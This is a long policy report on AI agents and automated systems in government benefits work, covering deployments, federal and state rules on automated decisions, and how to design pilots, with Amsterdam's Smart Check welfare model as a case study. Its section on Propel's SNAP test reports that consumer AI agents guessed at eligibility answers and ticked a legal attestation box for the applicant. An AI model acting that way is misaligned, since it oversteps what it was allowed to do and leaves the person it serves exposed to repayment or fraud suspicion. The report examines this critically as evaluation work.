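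Missouri and the US health department have been testing a Google service whose agents compare tax forms, leases and payslips for mismatched details and flag missing signatures. EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* reports that agency employees still make the consequential decisions and that the agents work within the permissions already set in each agency's software. Those permissions limit which files an agent can open, which matters more once it can search records on its own.

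Nevada's tool for drafting unemployment appeal rulings will cost $2.6 million, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of that by March 2026, according to *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Arab Times. The same agency dropped a plan to use AI for invoicing after concluding that it would not deliver the promised results. The cancellation shows that the agency held at least one AI project to a standard, which makes its decision to continue with the appeals tool somewhat more credible.

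### Systems that act or decide

Alaska's request goes further than any of these. In November 2025 the State of Alaska (2025) asked suppliers about adding agents to myAlaska, its mobile app for state services. The agents would fill in forms, retrieve documents, check eligibility and handle the "autonomous completion of multi-step government service transactions" based on a user's consent and preferences. The state wanted this within 120 days. It also asked for audit trails, tests for misuse and hallucination (when a model makes up false information), and ways for people to override and correct the agents.

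Residents' control would depend on what they consent to. Someone who approves each transaction can see the income figure before the agent sends it, while someone who has agreed in advance to all renewals learns what it sent only afterwards, possibly from a notice that her benefits have stopped. An audit trail would help her prove what happened, but she would still be without benefits in the meantime.

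In October 2025, Abu Dhabi's government announced AutoGov, a feature of its TAMM app that carries out recurring tasks, such as renewing licences and paying bills, for users who choose to automate them. Mistakes in these tasks are easier to spot and reverse than mistakes about eligibility. In China, the Futian district of Shenzhen said in February 2025 that it had put 70 "AI digital employees" to work on government tasks, using the model DeepSeek, and that each had a human guardian responsible for it. Both accounts come from the governments themselves.

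Kansas is at the top of the scale, though possibly with older technology. According to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), its labour department replaced a 1970s system in 29 months, and the new one adjudicates some cases automatically while staff concentrate on those that need judgement. The old system was available only 65% of the time. The new one runs around the clock, and training a new employee takes two weeks instead of eight. PYMNTS presents this as part of a move to agentic AI, but auto-adjudication does not require a language model, and MiDAS did it with fixed rules in 2013. The published gains are in speed and availability, on which MiDAS also impressed its consultants, and do not show how many determinations were right.

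Outside benefits, Texas let software score most of the written answers in its state school tests in 2024, with people rescoring about a quarter of them. The software makes official judgements about individuals, but it performs a single step and is not an agent. PYMNTS cites Tennessee as a state working on governance before it deploys agents.

### What officials claim and what they have measured

A state agency said its AI system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules" and cleared a massive backlog of claims in a month. Ho and colleagues quote this as an example of agencies rushing towards AI without adequate safeguards. Clearing a backlog shows that a system is fast, but testing whether it learned the rules would require experts who know the law to check a random sample of its determinations before seeing its reasoning.

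If the system was trained on past determinations, it learned to decide as staff had, which is not always what the law requires. In the 2010s, states met the federal quality standard for unemployment determinations only about half the time, so even a system that reproduced their decisions perfectly could make many that federal reviewers would fail.

Galluzi, a Nevada official whose office wrote the state's AI policy, told StateScoop that a tool for cutting the unemployment backlog was 99.99% accurate and that two senior analysts had the final say on each claim. That is one error in 10,000 cases. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher, an agency would have to check about 30,000 cases and find no errors. That is about three times Nevada's whole appeals backlog in 2024, so the figure may not come from a measurement. The contract for the state's appeals tool requires only 90%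 accuracy. Galluzi may have been describing another tool or a narrower task, such as extracting dates, and the figure means little without a definition of "accurate."

Claims about speed are similarly weak when they depend on how quickly people review the drafts. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, told Futurism that Nevada would save the time it expects only if the review were very cursory.

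Counts of people can also mislead. Anthropic says a chatbot it built for SUN Bucks, a summer food benefit for schoolchildren, simplified access to information for more than 600,000 Marylanders. That is the number of people who receive the benefit, and some of them may never have opened the chatbot. The Banner credits the chatbot with helping 18,000 new families get food support. That figure is closer to an outcome, but some of those families would have enrolled anyway.

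### Agents that apply on a person's behalf

Applicants can also use agents themselves, even if the state has not bought one. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a test by Propel, a company that makes an app for people on food aid. Propel's staff asked two consumer products, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, to fill in the online SNAP forms in California and Florida for an invented applicant who was single, lived alone, had no income and paid $1,000 a month in rent from savings. The staff gave the agents nine pieces of information and told them not to submit anything.

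Both agents found the official websites and the right programme, although neither site uses the phrase "food stamps" from the request. Claude pointed out that the balances on a bank statement and the form differed. But neither agent finished within an hour without help. Claude froze the Florida page when it tried to get past a drop-down menu, and ChatGPT got stuck in loops after clicking on the wrong things.

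The agents could have avoided the more serious mistakes by asking. The phone number had an extra digit, and both agents entered the first ten, even though Claude had noticed the problem. When the forms asked for a Social Security number, ChatGPT wrote that the applicant didn't have one, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both guessed at answers that could affect eligibility or the size of the benefit, and both ticked the box confirming that she had read the legal statement.

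This was an informal test of two products on one simple household, and newer models are much more capable, so they may no longer have trouble with menus. But better navigation alone would not stop an agent from guessing. It could make guessing more dangerous, because an applicant has less reason to check the earlier pages when the agent reaches the last one smoothly. If a guess about her income is wrong, she will usually have to repay any overpayment, and because she signed the form, an investigator who finds the false statement may suspect her of fraud.

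Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* recounts an earlier attempt to automate applications that also caused problems for agencies. In 2015 Intuit, the maker of TurboTax tax software, began faxing SNAP applications to states on its users' behalf. Some of the faxes contained only special characters and symbols. The federal government had to issue emergency guidance, and Intuit shut the service down by 30 January. Propel concludes that agents should act like the outreach workers who help people prepare an application but don't sign it, because under current US law an AI agent can't bear legal liability. Under its principles, users would see the full text of any legal statement before an agent ticked it, and would review every answer that could affect their eligibility. Propel has a business interest in the outcome because it hopes to help set the standard for such agents,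 but both rules would have prevented mistakes in its own test.

### Is AI already flooding government offices?

People submit more requests to government when submitting them is easier. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looks for signs that AI is having this effect on a larger scale. It defines flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. Its definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots, since most can now search the web.

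The researchers used language models to search 13 areas of government in 12 countries and found 2,288 services to investigate. They then used other model calls to gather evidence on each service and review it sceptically, and a person made the final choice. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Eighty-four cases in 11 countries met all three conditions.

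In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The study found no clear use of agents that navigate government websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, with half showing both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Those courts' caseload rose by 55% in 2025, which some of the courts attributed largely to AI. Most people seemed to be acting in good faith, but some in Brazil used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits.

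Schmitz and colleagues overstate the evidence when they argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. Officials read the same news, and blaming AI for a backlog is easier than blaming a lack of staff. The researchers also kept only cases in which someone had already blamed AI, so the agreement among those cases comes partly from the method. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those, volume began to rise before ChatGPT came out. The researchers say that their data can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes.

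The share of longer and more complex requests may also be high because officials can recognise AI's style in a 40-page letter, while a form that an agent filled in looks like any other. If agents are already submitting benefit forms, this study would probably have missed them.

So far the strain has been moderate. Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, usually with small steps. They introduced AI tools of their own in 21 cases, made it harder to submit requests in 14, and made minor changes to the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest risk where a successful request is worth a lot of money and a complicated process has kept most people from trying, as in courts and tax claims.

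### What nearly free filing would mean for staff

Benefit appeals fit that description better than SNAP applications. An appeal can be any length, the agency must respond, and overturning a fraud finding can be worth thousands of dollars to the person appealing. A household has little to gain from submitting several SNAP applications.

An agency's workload is the number of cases multiplied by the time each takes, so it grows faster when submissions become both longer and more numerous. Suppose an office hears 1,000 appeals a month and spends three hours on each, for a total of 3,000 hours. If filings rise by 55%, as they did in the German courts, and longer submissions add an hour to each case, the office needs 6,200 hours. Software that saved two hours per case would cut that to 3,100, close to the original workload. Software that saved one hour per case would cut it to 4,650, and the office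 would still need over 50% more staff than it started with.

A SNAP application needs only a name, an address and a signature to be valid and start the state's 30-day processing deadline. An AI agent could submit one in moments, but the state must still interview the applicant. Missouri's calls averaged 22 minutes, so 10,000 extra applicants would need about 3,700 hours on the phone even if each called only once. Applications full of guesses would also take more work to check, and any errors that caseworkers missed would raise the state's payment error rate.

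Many of the extra cases would be justified, though. People appealed only 4,955 of Michigan's 67,739 fraud findings from the MiDAS period. If a free AI agent had led people to appeal half of them, the hearing office would have faced nearly seven times as many cases. Since the agency later withdrew 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, about 20,000 of the additional appeals would probably have succeeded, and the agency's own mistakes would have caused most of the increase.

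Agencies that need a quick fix tend to make filing harder. Many places forbid fees for welfare applications, so the remaining options include closing online channels, requiring visits in person or blocking automated access. Schmitz and colleagues warn that these measures most deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. The measures could also shut out disabled applicants who rely on an agent to complete the form. Checking identity online would let an agency limit how often each person files, but it takes longer to set up and doesn't limit the length of a filing, such as a 4,000-page letter.

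Propel suggests marking applications that an agent helped prepare, which California's benefits website already allows. An agency could then compare refusals, errors and processing times for those applications with the rest. Before deciding whether to block agents, it could find out whether they were bringing in eligible people or mostly adding work.

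## What rules limit how states and cities may use AI in decisions about people?

The strictest limits on AI in American benefits offices are conditions on federal funding. Most predate language models. Congress and federal agencies wrote them to keep politicians and private contractors out of benefit decisions, so the rules specify which employees may decide a case but often not how much of the work software may do. State AI laws mostly require agencies to list and assess their systems, and many of the officials in charge of AI lack the staff or power to enforce more.

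### Food aid and Medicaid: who may decide

Several programmes require "merit staff", public employees who get and keep their jobs based on ability and are legally protected from political pressure. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Outsourcing of Unemployment Compensation Administrative Functions* (2000), the reason is that such employees can apply the law without undue outside influence.

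In SNAP, the law reserves certification for merit staff. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, certification includes the interview, the determination of eligibility and benefit level, and any case change that may affect either. The agency has seen systemic failures where states gave parts of this work to contractors. Read strictly, the rule bars an AI agent from conducting the required interview or entering a new income figure that changes someone's benefit.

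USDA allows somewhat more than that. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists bots that states may run after simply notifying the department, because they follow fixed rules and use no discretion. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes periodic reports from households with no changes and passes the rest to a merit worker. A Texas bot compares case files with state and federal death records. When it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case and triggers a notice of adverse action without an employee acting first. That is a small step towards software ending benefits by itself, though it covers a narrow set of cases and a person wrongly matched would at least get a letter.

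A state must get USDA's approval before it uses AI or any software that flags case files for checks beyond the standard ones. Michigan's MiCARA and Nevada's risk score both flag files in this way. The state has to show how it will limit bias and explain the likely effects on privacy, security, access to the programme and the duties of merit staff. It must also describe how it will audit individual actions by the technology when someone appeals. To audit an agent, the state needs a record of each search, message and change in a case.

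The memo sets no minimum accuracy, does not require states to publish their requests, and leaves open whether USDA could approve an agent that determines eligibility. Like other guidance, it lacks the force of law, but the regulations behind it are binding. A state whose plan conflicts with SNAP's governing law must request a demonstration project, which must include a robust evaluation and not raise costs.

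The merit rule is now under review. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, withdrew guidance that had limited states to government employees in many federally funded programmes. States may now choose their staffing method unless another law dictates one, and SNAP has such a law. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), the USDA Food and Nutrition Service told states that the department was still working out how the change fits with that law, and invited them to propose demonstration projects in which other staff certify cases. The invitation concerns people, such as contractors, and does not mention software. A state could still try to use it as a precedent for an AI agent, which would be easier than arguing that the existing rule already allows one.

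In *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025), the North Carolina Department of Health and Human Services told counties that temporary or agency staff may decide SNAP cases if another county hired them on merit. Counties must keep those workers away from Medicaid decisions.

USDA also calls for states to report quarterly on major changes, from the quarter before a pilot until a year after full rollout, with extra figures on bots and non-merit staff. This comes from a January 2026 notice, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarises federal regulations. USDA's Food and Nutrition Administration, which took that name in June 2026, would then have a before-and-after record for each state.

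Medicaid's rule is shorter and leaves more room for software. The eCFR's *Single State agency*, as in force in July 2026, makes a state's Medicaid agency responsible for eligibility and lets it delegate the decision only to another government agency with merit-based personnel standards, so a state cannot delegate it to a private company such as Deloitte. But the rule does not mention software, and Tennessee's agency let its own system approve cases overnight.

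Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, found a small but growing number of states using AI in eligibility work, for example to read uploaded documents and improve data matching. This work will increase from January 2027, when states that expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults must check those adults' eligibility every six months and apply work requirements to them. H.R. 1 also delayed for ten years the enforcement of a 2024 regulation that would have given people at least 15 days to answer a request for information when they apply, and 30 days at renewal. That regulation would have done more than the merit rule does to protect someone who doesn't answer an AI agent's message.

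### Unemployment insurance: no fraud finding by machine

The clearest prohibition on automated decisions is in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015). Agency staff, not an automated system, must make any finding of fraud, because it requires judging credibility and intent. Before any finding of overpayment, the state must investigate, tell the person what it has learned and give her a chance to respond. If her account conflicts with the agency's information, the agency must contact her again and let her rebut that information. The department still listed the letter as active in August 2026, with no expiry date.

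The U.S. Department of Labor's 2017 follow-up answers to states, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, say when software may issue overpayment determinations that do not involve fraud. An automated system may do so if the state has properly notified the claimant, the claimant has not replied, and the employer or someone else has supplied enough information to establish the overpayment and its amount for the week in question. The state must check any database match with the employer or the claimant, even if a second database agrees.

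Under the same answers, a state may not spread a quarter's wages across its weeks. It may spread wages only within a pay period of a month or less, and only after it has tried again to get weekly figures and has let the claimant respond. This reduces the averaging error but doesn't remove it. The laid-off worker, for example, earned $1,200 a week for the first five weeks of the quarter. If her employer reported pay in four-week periods, the second period would contain only her $1,200 for week five. Spread evenly, that becomes $300 in each of weeks five to eight, so three of her weeks on benefits would look wrong instead of all eight.

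A claimant's failure to reply to a request has a more limited effect than it had in Michigan. A state may stop her current payments if it warned her of the consequences and gave her a reasonable time to reply, but it cannot treat her silence as proof that earlier payments were wrong. However, state law can set a reply period as short as seven days for a database match. An agent could find a match, write to the claimant and stop her payments within a couple of weeks, and neither of these documents clearly requires an employee to look at the case first.

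The Labor Department's 2000 letter on outsourcing might require a human decision-maker for unemployment benefits. It classes the decision to pay or refuse benefits as work for merit staff, along with claims-taking, fact-finding and first appeals. States may outsource data processing because, the department reasoned, it involves no discretion and does not affect who is eligible. A language model from an outside supplier does not fit that division. The department said fact-finding depends heavily on discretion because someone has to ask the necessary questions, and in New Hampshire and Utah the supplier's model chooses follow-up questions. But the letter also allows outsiders to gather information and make recommendations, and a state would probably describe the tool that way. Nevada's use of AI to draft appeal rulings is easier to defend, as long as the referee actually makes the decision.

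The table applies these rules to an agent that checks a person's income.

| Agent's step | SNAP | Unemployment insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Search a wage database for mismatches | Yes, with USDA's prior approval if it uses AI | Yes, but the state must verify any match |
| Question the person | Not in place of the required interview | Unclear, because fact-finding is work for merit staff |
| Stop payments after no reply | Merit staff make changes that affect benefits | Unclear; the state must warn her and allow an appeal |
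| Find an overpayment without fraud | No specific answer in the automation memo | Yes, if she was notified, did not reply and the weekly evidence is sufficient |
| Find fraud | Needs a hearing, a court ruling or the person's agreement | No; staff must decide |

Kansas's automatic adjudication could comply with these rules, depending on which claims the software decides. The Labor Department does not approve products in advance. It leaves states to make sure that what they buy is legal, but can object later. A federal rule change has let states staff job-centre services without merit employees since 19 October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *States may get to hire employment-service staff without merit rules*. The change does not cover unemployment benefits.

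### What states require of themselves

Connecticut was early to regulate how its own agencies use AI. A 2023 law, Public Act 23-16, requires a yearly public inventory of their AI systems. Each entry must record whether the system makes decisions independently or only informs them, and whether the state assessed its impact before using it. Since February 2024, agencies have had to assess new systems for unlawful discrimination before putting them into service. The inventory lets a lawyer or journalist find an automated decision system without waiting for someone to be harmed, but it does not show how often the system is wrong.

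New York briefly went further. The LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, would have barred state agencies from using automated decision systems in public benefits without meaningful human review. Legislators amended it within months to focus on an inventory of state AI systems and the disclosure of software used in hiring, so benefits claimants may no longer be guaranteed that review.

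Texas passed two laws on this in 2025. One, which took effect in January 2026, requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The other requires state agencies to list their AI systems and applies closer scrutiny to those that control decisions about access to government services. The disclosure requirement would cover an agent that interviews an applicant, but not necessarily a model that reads her payslips in the background.

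Colorado's 2024 AI act covered decisions about essential government services, among others. However, it placed its duties on companies and others doing business in the state, a description that fits suppliers better than public agencies. In 2025 legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026 so that they could rewrite the act, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to current obligations.

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws, but mainly those that bind companies. His 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to propose a federal law to displace them. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes the order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws, but a president cannot repeal state law by order. The order told the advisers to leave state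 governments' own purchase and use of AI out of the proposed law. That exception does not cover the lawsuits, but a state that tells its own agencies to keep a person in charge of benefits is an unlikely target. A separate bill to override state laws, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in November 2026.

### Europe

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Suppliers must test and document these systems and design them for human oversight. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights and tell those affected that the system is involved. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and member governments then backed 2 December 2027 as the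 new date for this category.

The older General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, although national laws can make exceptions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By that reasoning, an agency cannot avoid the restriction merely by having an employee accept the score, which is the kind of rubber-stamping Green criticises in American oversight rules.

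Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022. Entries typically explain what a system is for, what data it uses and how staff supervise it. A register helps only if the agency fills it in candidly. Rotterdam's welfare score showed that a system's worst fault may become visible only when outsiders get access to the model itself.

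### Advice, and the people who have to apply it

Few of these rules mention agents. The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026), from the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, gives state and local governments voluntary, practical guidance on agents, covering oversight, security, transparency and accountability. A federal summary for agencies that run cash welfare recommends using the playbook before adopting an agent, to decide where AI would improve the work and where human review remains essential, and to consider privacy, bias, reliability and accountability. The playbook leaves each agency to decide which work to give an agent and which to give an employee, whereas the Labor Department has decided this for fraud.

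Someone in each state has to make agencies comply with these rules. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that at least 46 states now have someone directing AI. It also describes a November survey of 33 states and territories by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO). Three-quarters of the AI directors who responded were the first to hold their job in its present form. Of the states and territories surveyed, 97% had AI policies or guidance, and 83% had a process for reviewing agencies' proposed uses of AI.

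The officers' powers are weaker. Although 72% had jurisdiction over every executive agency, only 44% could set statewide AI standards on their own, and another 16% shared that power. Just over half could enforce the standards. About 56% of the states had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% of respondents named understaffing as one of their biggest challenges. Chief information officers, not legislatures, created most of the posts, so a successor could presumably abolish them as easily. The officers' jurisdiction over state agencies may not extend to county benefits offices.

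### Would these rules have stopped MiDAS?

The rule on averaged wages would have had the largest effect, because both the software and the investigators relied on them. The rule on failure to reply would also have helped. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits before the agency sent her questionnaire, so there were no current payments to suspend, and her failure to reply could not have proved that she had been overpaid. The department also expects states to try contacting people by email or phone, particularly after their benefit year ends.

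The ban on automated fraud findings would have stopped the findings that MiDAS made alone, but not those that investigators reached with the same logic trees. The letter came two months after Michigan had turned off the automatic findings. It was presented as a reminder of existing law, and a 1971 Supreme Court decision, *California Department of Human Resources v. Java*, already required states to hear both sides before deciding on unemployment benefits. That general duty had not restrained Michigan, but a specific ban issued before MiDAS launched would have been harder to miss.

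The merit rule was in force throughout but did not prevent any of this. Michigan employees wrote the logic trees, so officials could see the software as carrying out decisions that public servants had already made. Requiring advance approval, as USDA does, might have worked better, because Michigan would have had to explain how it would reconstruct the software's actions for an appeal.

In 2013, legislators could have learned from an inventory like Connecticut's that a computer was issuing fraud findings by itself, though the officials who bought MiDAS knew that and wanted it. A law that applies only to AI also might not have covered the system. The EU's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which fairly describes MiDAS.

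## What makes a state or city pilot a real test?

Few of the rules on AI in benefits offices require an agency to show that a system makes good decisions before using it on everyone. A pilot can supply that evidence, but only if its results could lead the agency to reject the system. Amsterdam ran such a pilot in 2023 for Smart Check, software that scored welfare applications, and dropped it.

### What a trial has to contain

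To judge a system, an agency has to know what would have happened without it. The previous year's figures are a weak guide. In Colorado's trial, for example, staff working without AI also beat the agency's old questionnaires. Random assignment gives a fairer comparison. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomizing who gets the AI, who gets it first, or who receives training and encouragement to use it. This need not disrupt an office. San Francisco already assigns interview dates for SNAP renewals at random to spread caseworkers' work across the month (Homonoff and Somerville, 2020), and a county could choose cases for an AI check in the same way.

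*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several things that can spoil the comparison: control-group staff who quietly use a chatbot, habits that spread between colleagues, and updates to the model during the trial. A contract can fix the model's version for the length of the trial. Randomly assigning whole offices instead of individual cases keeps habits from spreading between colleagues in different groups, but randomizing ten offices gives a much less precise estimate than randomizing ten thousand cases.

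The trial has to measure wrongful refusals as well as overpayments, because refusing eligible families can lower the payment error rate. Reviewers should recheck a sample of refusals and closures in both groups, without knowing which group each case came from. They should also contact households that dropped out to learn whether they still qualified. Finally, they need to recheck a random sample of the cases the software passed as correct, since nobody else will look at those again.

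An agency should decide before the trial what result would end it. Indiana's call-centre system shows what can happen otherwise. The state moved 12 counties to the system in October 2007, and by December it had a backlog of about 11,000 documents. It added 27 counties in March 2008 and 20 more in May. By early 2009 the number of lost documents had reached nearly 283,000. A rule against adding counties while the backlog was growing might have confined the damage to the first 12.

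Finally, the agency should publish its plan before the pilot and its results afterwards, whatever they are, and say which model it used. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers test them on new data. It proposes a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 200 trials. That is too strict for a county deciding whether to halt a pilot that seems to be hurting people, but it makes more sense for a claimed benefit that may lead other states to copy the pilot.

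### Shadow mode and staggered rollout

In shadow mode, an agency runs the software on current cases, then records and checks its decisions without acting on them. The agency can hide the output from caseworkers and have experts examine cases where the software and caseworkers disagree. Nobody loses money if the software is wrong. But a shadow test cannot show whether caseworkers would follow a bad suggestion or whether claimants would understand the software's letters.

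A staggered rollout can answer those questions. The agency introduces the system in a few counties at a time and compares them with the counties still waiting. Suppose that during a recession the caseload rises from 10,000 households to 11,000 in the waiting counties but falls from 10,000 to 9,350 in the counties with the new system. That is a 6.5% drop, but without the new system those counties would probably have reached 11,000 too, so the real loss is 15%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two sets of counties would otherwise have followed the same trend.

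Indiana carried out a staggered rollout without meaning to run an experiment. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used records of nearly 3 million recipients to compare the 59 counties that got the new system with most of those that did not. After one year, the system had cut enrolment in SNAP by 15%, in cash welfare by 24% and in Medicaid by 4%. These estimates isolate the system's effect, unlike the count of a million refused applications. Four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than in the others.

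Wu and Meyer also found that the system mostly deterred new applicants who were in less need, but at renewal it removed people with lower incomes, less education and more disability. A trial that followed only new applications would have missed the effect on renewals, which was worse.

SNAP caseloads in the two groups of counties had moved almost in parallel before the change, which supports the comparison. The comparison would have been stronger still if Indiana had chosen the counties at random. The state avoided its most populous counties at first, so the ones that switched were poorer and more rural. It also introduced all three waves within seven months, which left little time to learn from one before starting the next.

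### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam caseworkers read every welfare application and send the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It forecast that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

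The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual facts. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. Problems were therefore far more common in the training data than among the people the model would screen.

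The city consulted its data protection officer, outside experts and Deloitte, who all approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input", which is an accurate but incomplete description of its role.

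The city first tested the model in shadow mode, using it to score applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The test showed that the model was biased. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

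Whether a model is biased depends on how one measures bias. Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's results for the first version and calculated four common measures.

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | How many of the flagged applicants did not need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
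| False positive share | How many of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | How many of those who did not need investigating does it flag anyway? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appears unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures and to Dutch applicants on the fourth, the false discovery rate. Judging by the figures, investigators found something worth pursuing in about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones. When two groups differ like this, no imperfect model can treat them equally on all four measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But the investigators' judgements were subjective, as the city admitted, so any prejudice in them would have affected all four figures.

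The city then retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight and others less according to the applicant's nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model beat caseworkers by 20% in the city's internal accuracy tests. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

The live pilot ran for a few months in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. A flag could now lead to a real investigation, although an employee first checked whether it was justified and another made the final decision on the benefit. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch applicants and women. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

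Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which probably resulted from the unusual training data and is easy to fix. It could not explain why the bias had reversed, but chance may be part of the reason. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged about a tenth of them, a 22% gap would appear nearly one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike.

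The pilot also lacked a comparison group from the same period. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The pilot could therefore be compared only with the city's own earlier record.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have given the city three to four times as many cases. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended it in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a model that contained "enormous bias". The city had decided in advance what to measure, but staff and politicians still drew different conclusions from the same results. A threshold agreed beforehand would have settled whether a 22% gap was reason to stop or to collect more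 data.

People who followed the project also disagree about whether the city should have tried it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the flaws were impossible to fix because a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular districts. He argued that no test could check every combination. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, objected that the city had informed elected councillors only in the month it planned to start the pilot. She also asked how else the city could have used the money, which it estimates at €535,000.

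Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, replies that stopping was also a choice, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. The city had tested its caseworkers too, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Berkers has a point, but it supports fixing the caseworkers' screening rather than keeping a model that had the same biases and caused more investigations. De Zwart's objection about combinations applies equally to people.

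The pilot was worth running. For about half a million euros, Amsterdam learned that a model that had passed its shadow test failed in use, and it stopped after a few months. Rotterdam used its score for about four years and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested it for bias against vulnerable groups. Amsterdam also gave journalists several versions of its model and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally release. The city was less candid in the Dutch Algorithm Register. Its entry, *Researchworthiness*, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists better accuracy than staff among its advantages. Another city that read only this entry would not learn why Amsterdam gave it up.

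### How many cases does an audit need?

A random audit can be small and still expose a bad system. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions includes at least one wrong one is:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With 10% wrong and 30 cases, that is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

| True error rate | Chance that 30 cases reveal an error | Chance that 300 cases reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
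| 10% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 79% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

Showing that a system is good takes more cases. A system that gets 5% of decisions wrong could easily handle 30 cases without an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, an agency needs about 300 cases with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 475 cases in all to make the same claim, and if it finds two, about 630.

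MiDAS would have failed a random audit almost immediately. At the 85% reversal rate for findings that the software made alone, a random sample of two would have had a 98% chance of including an unsupported finding, and a sample of 30 would have included about 25. At $150 per finding for an investigator's check, auditing 30 findings would have cost $4,500, compared with the $20.8 million that the agency eventually refunded.

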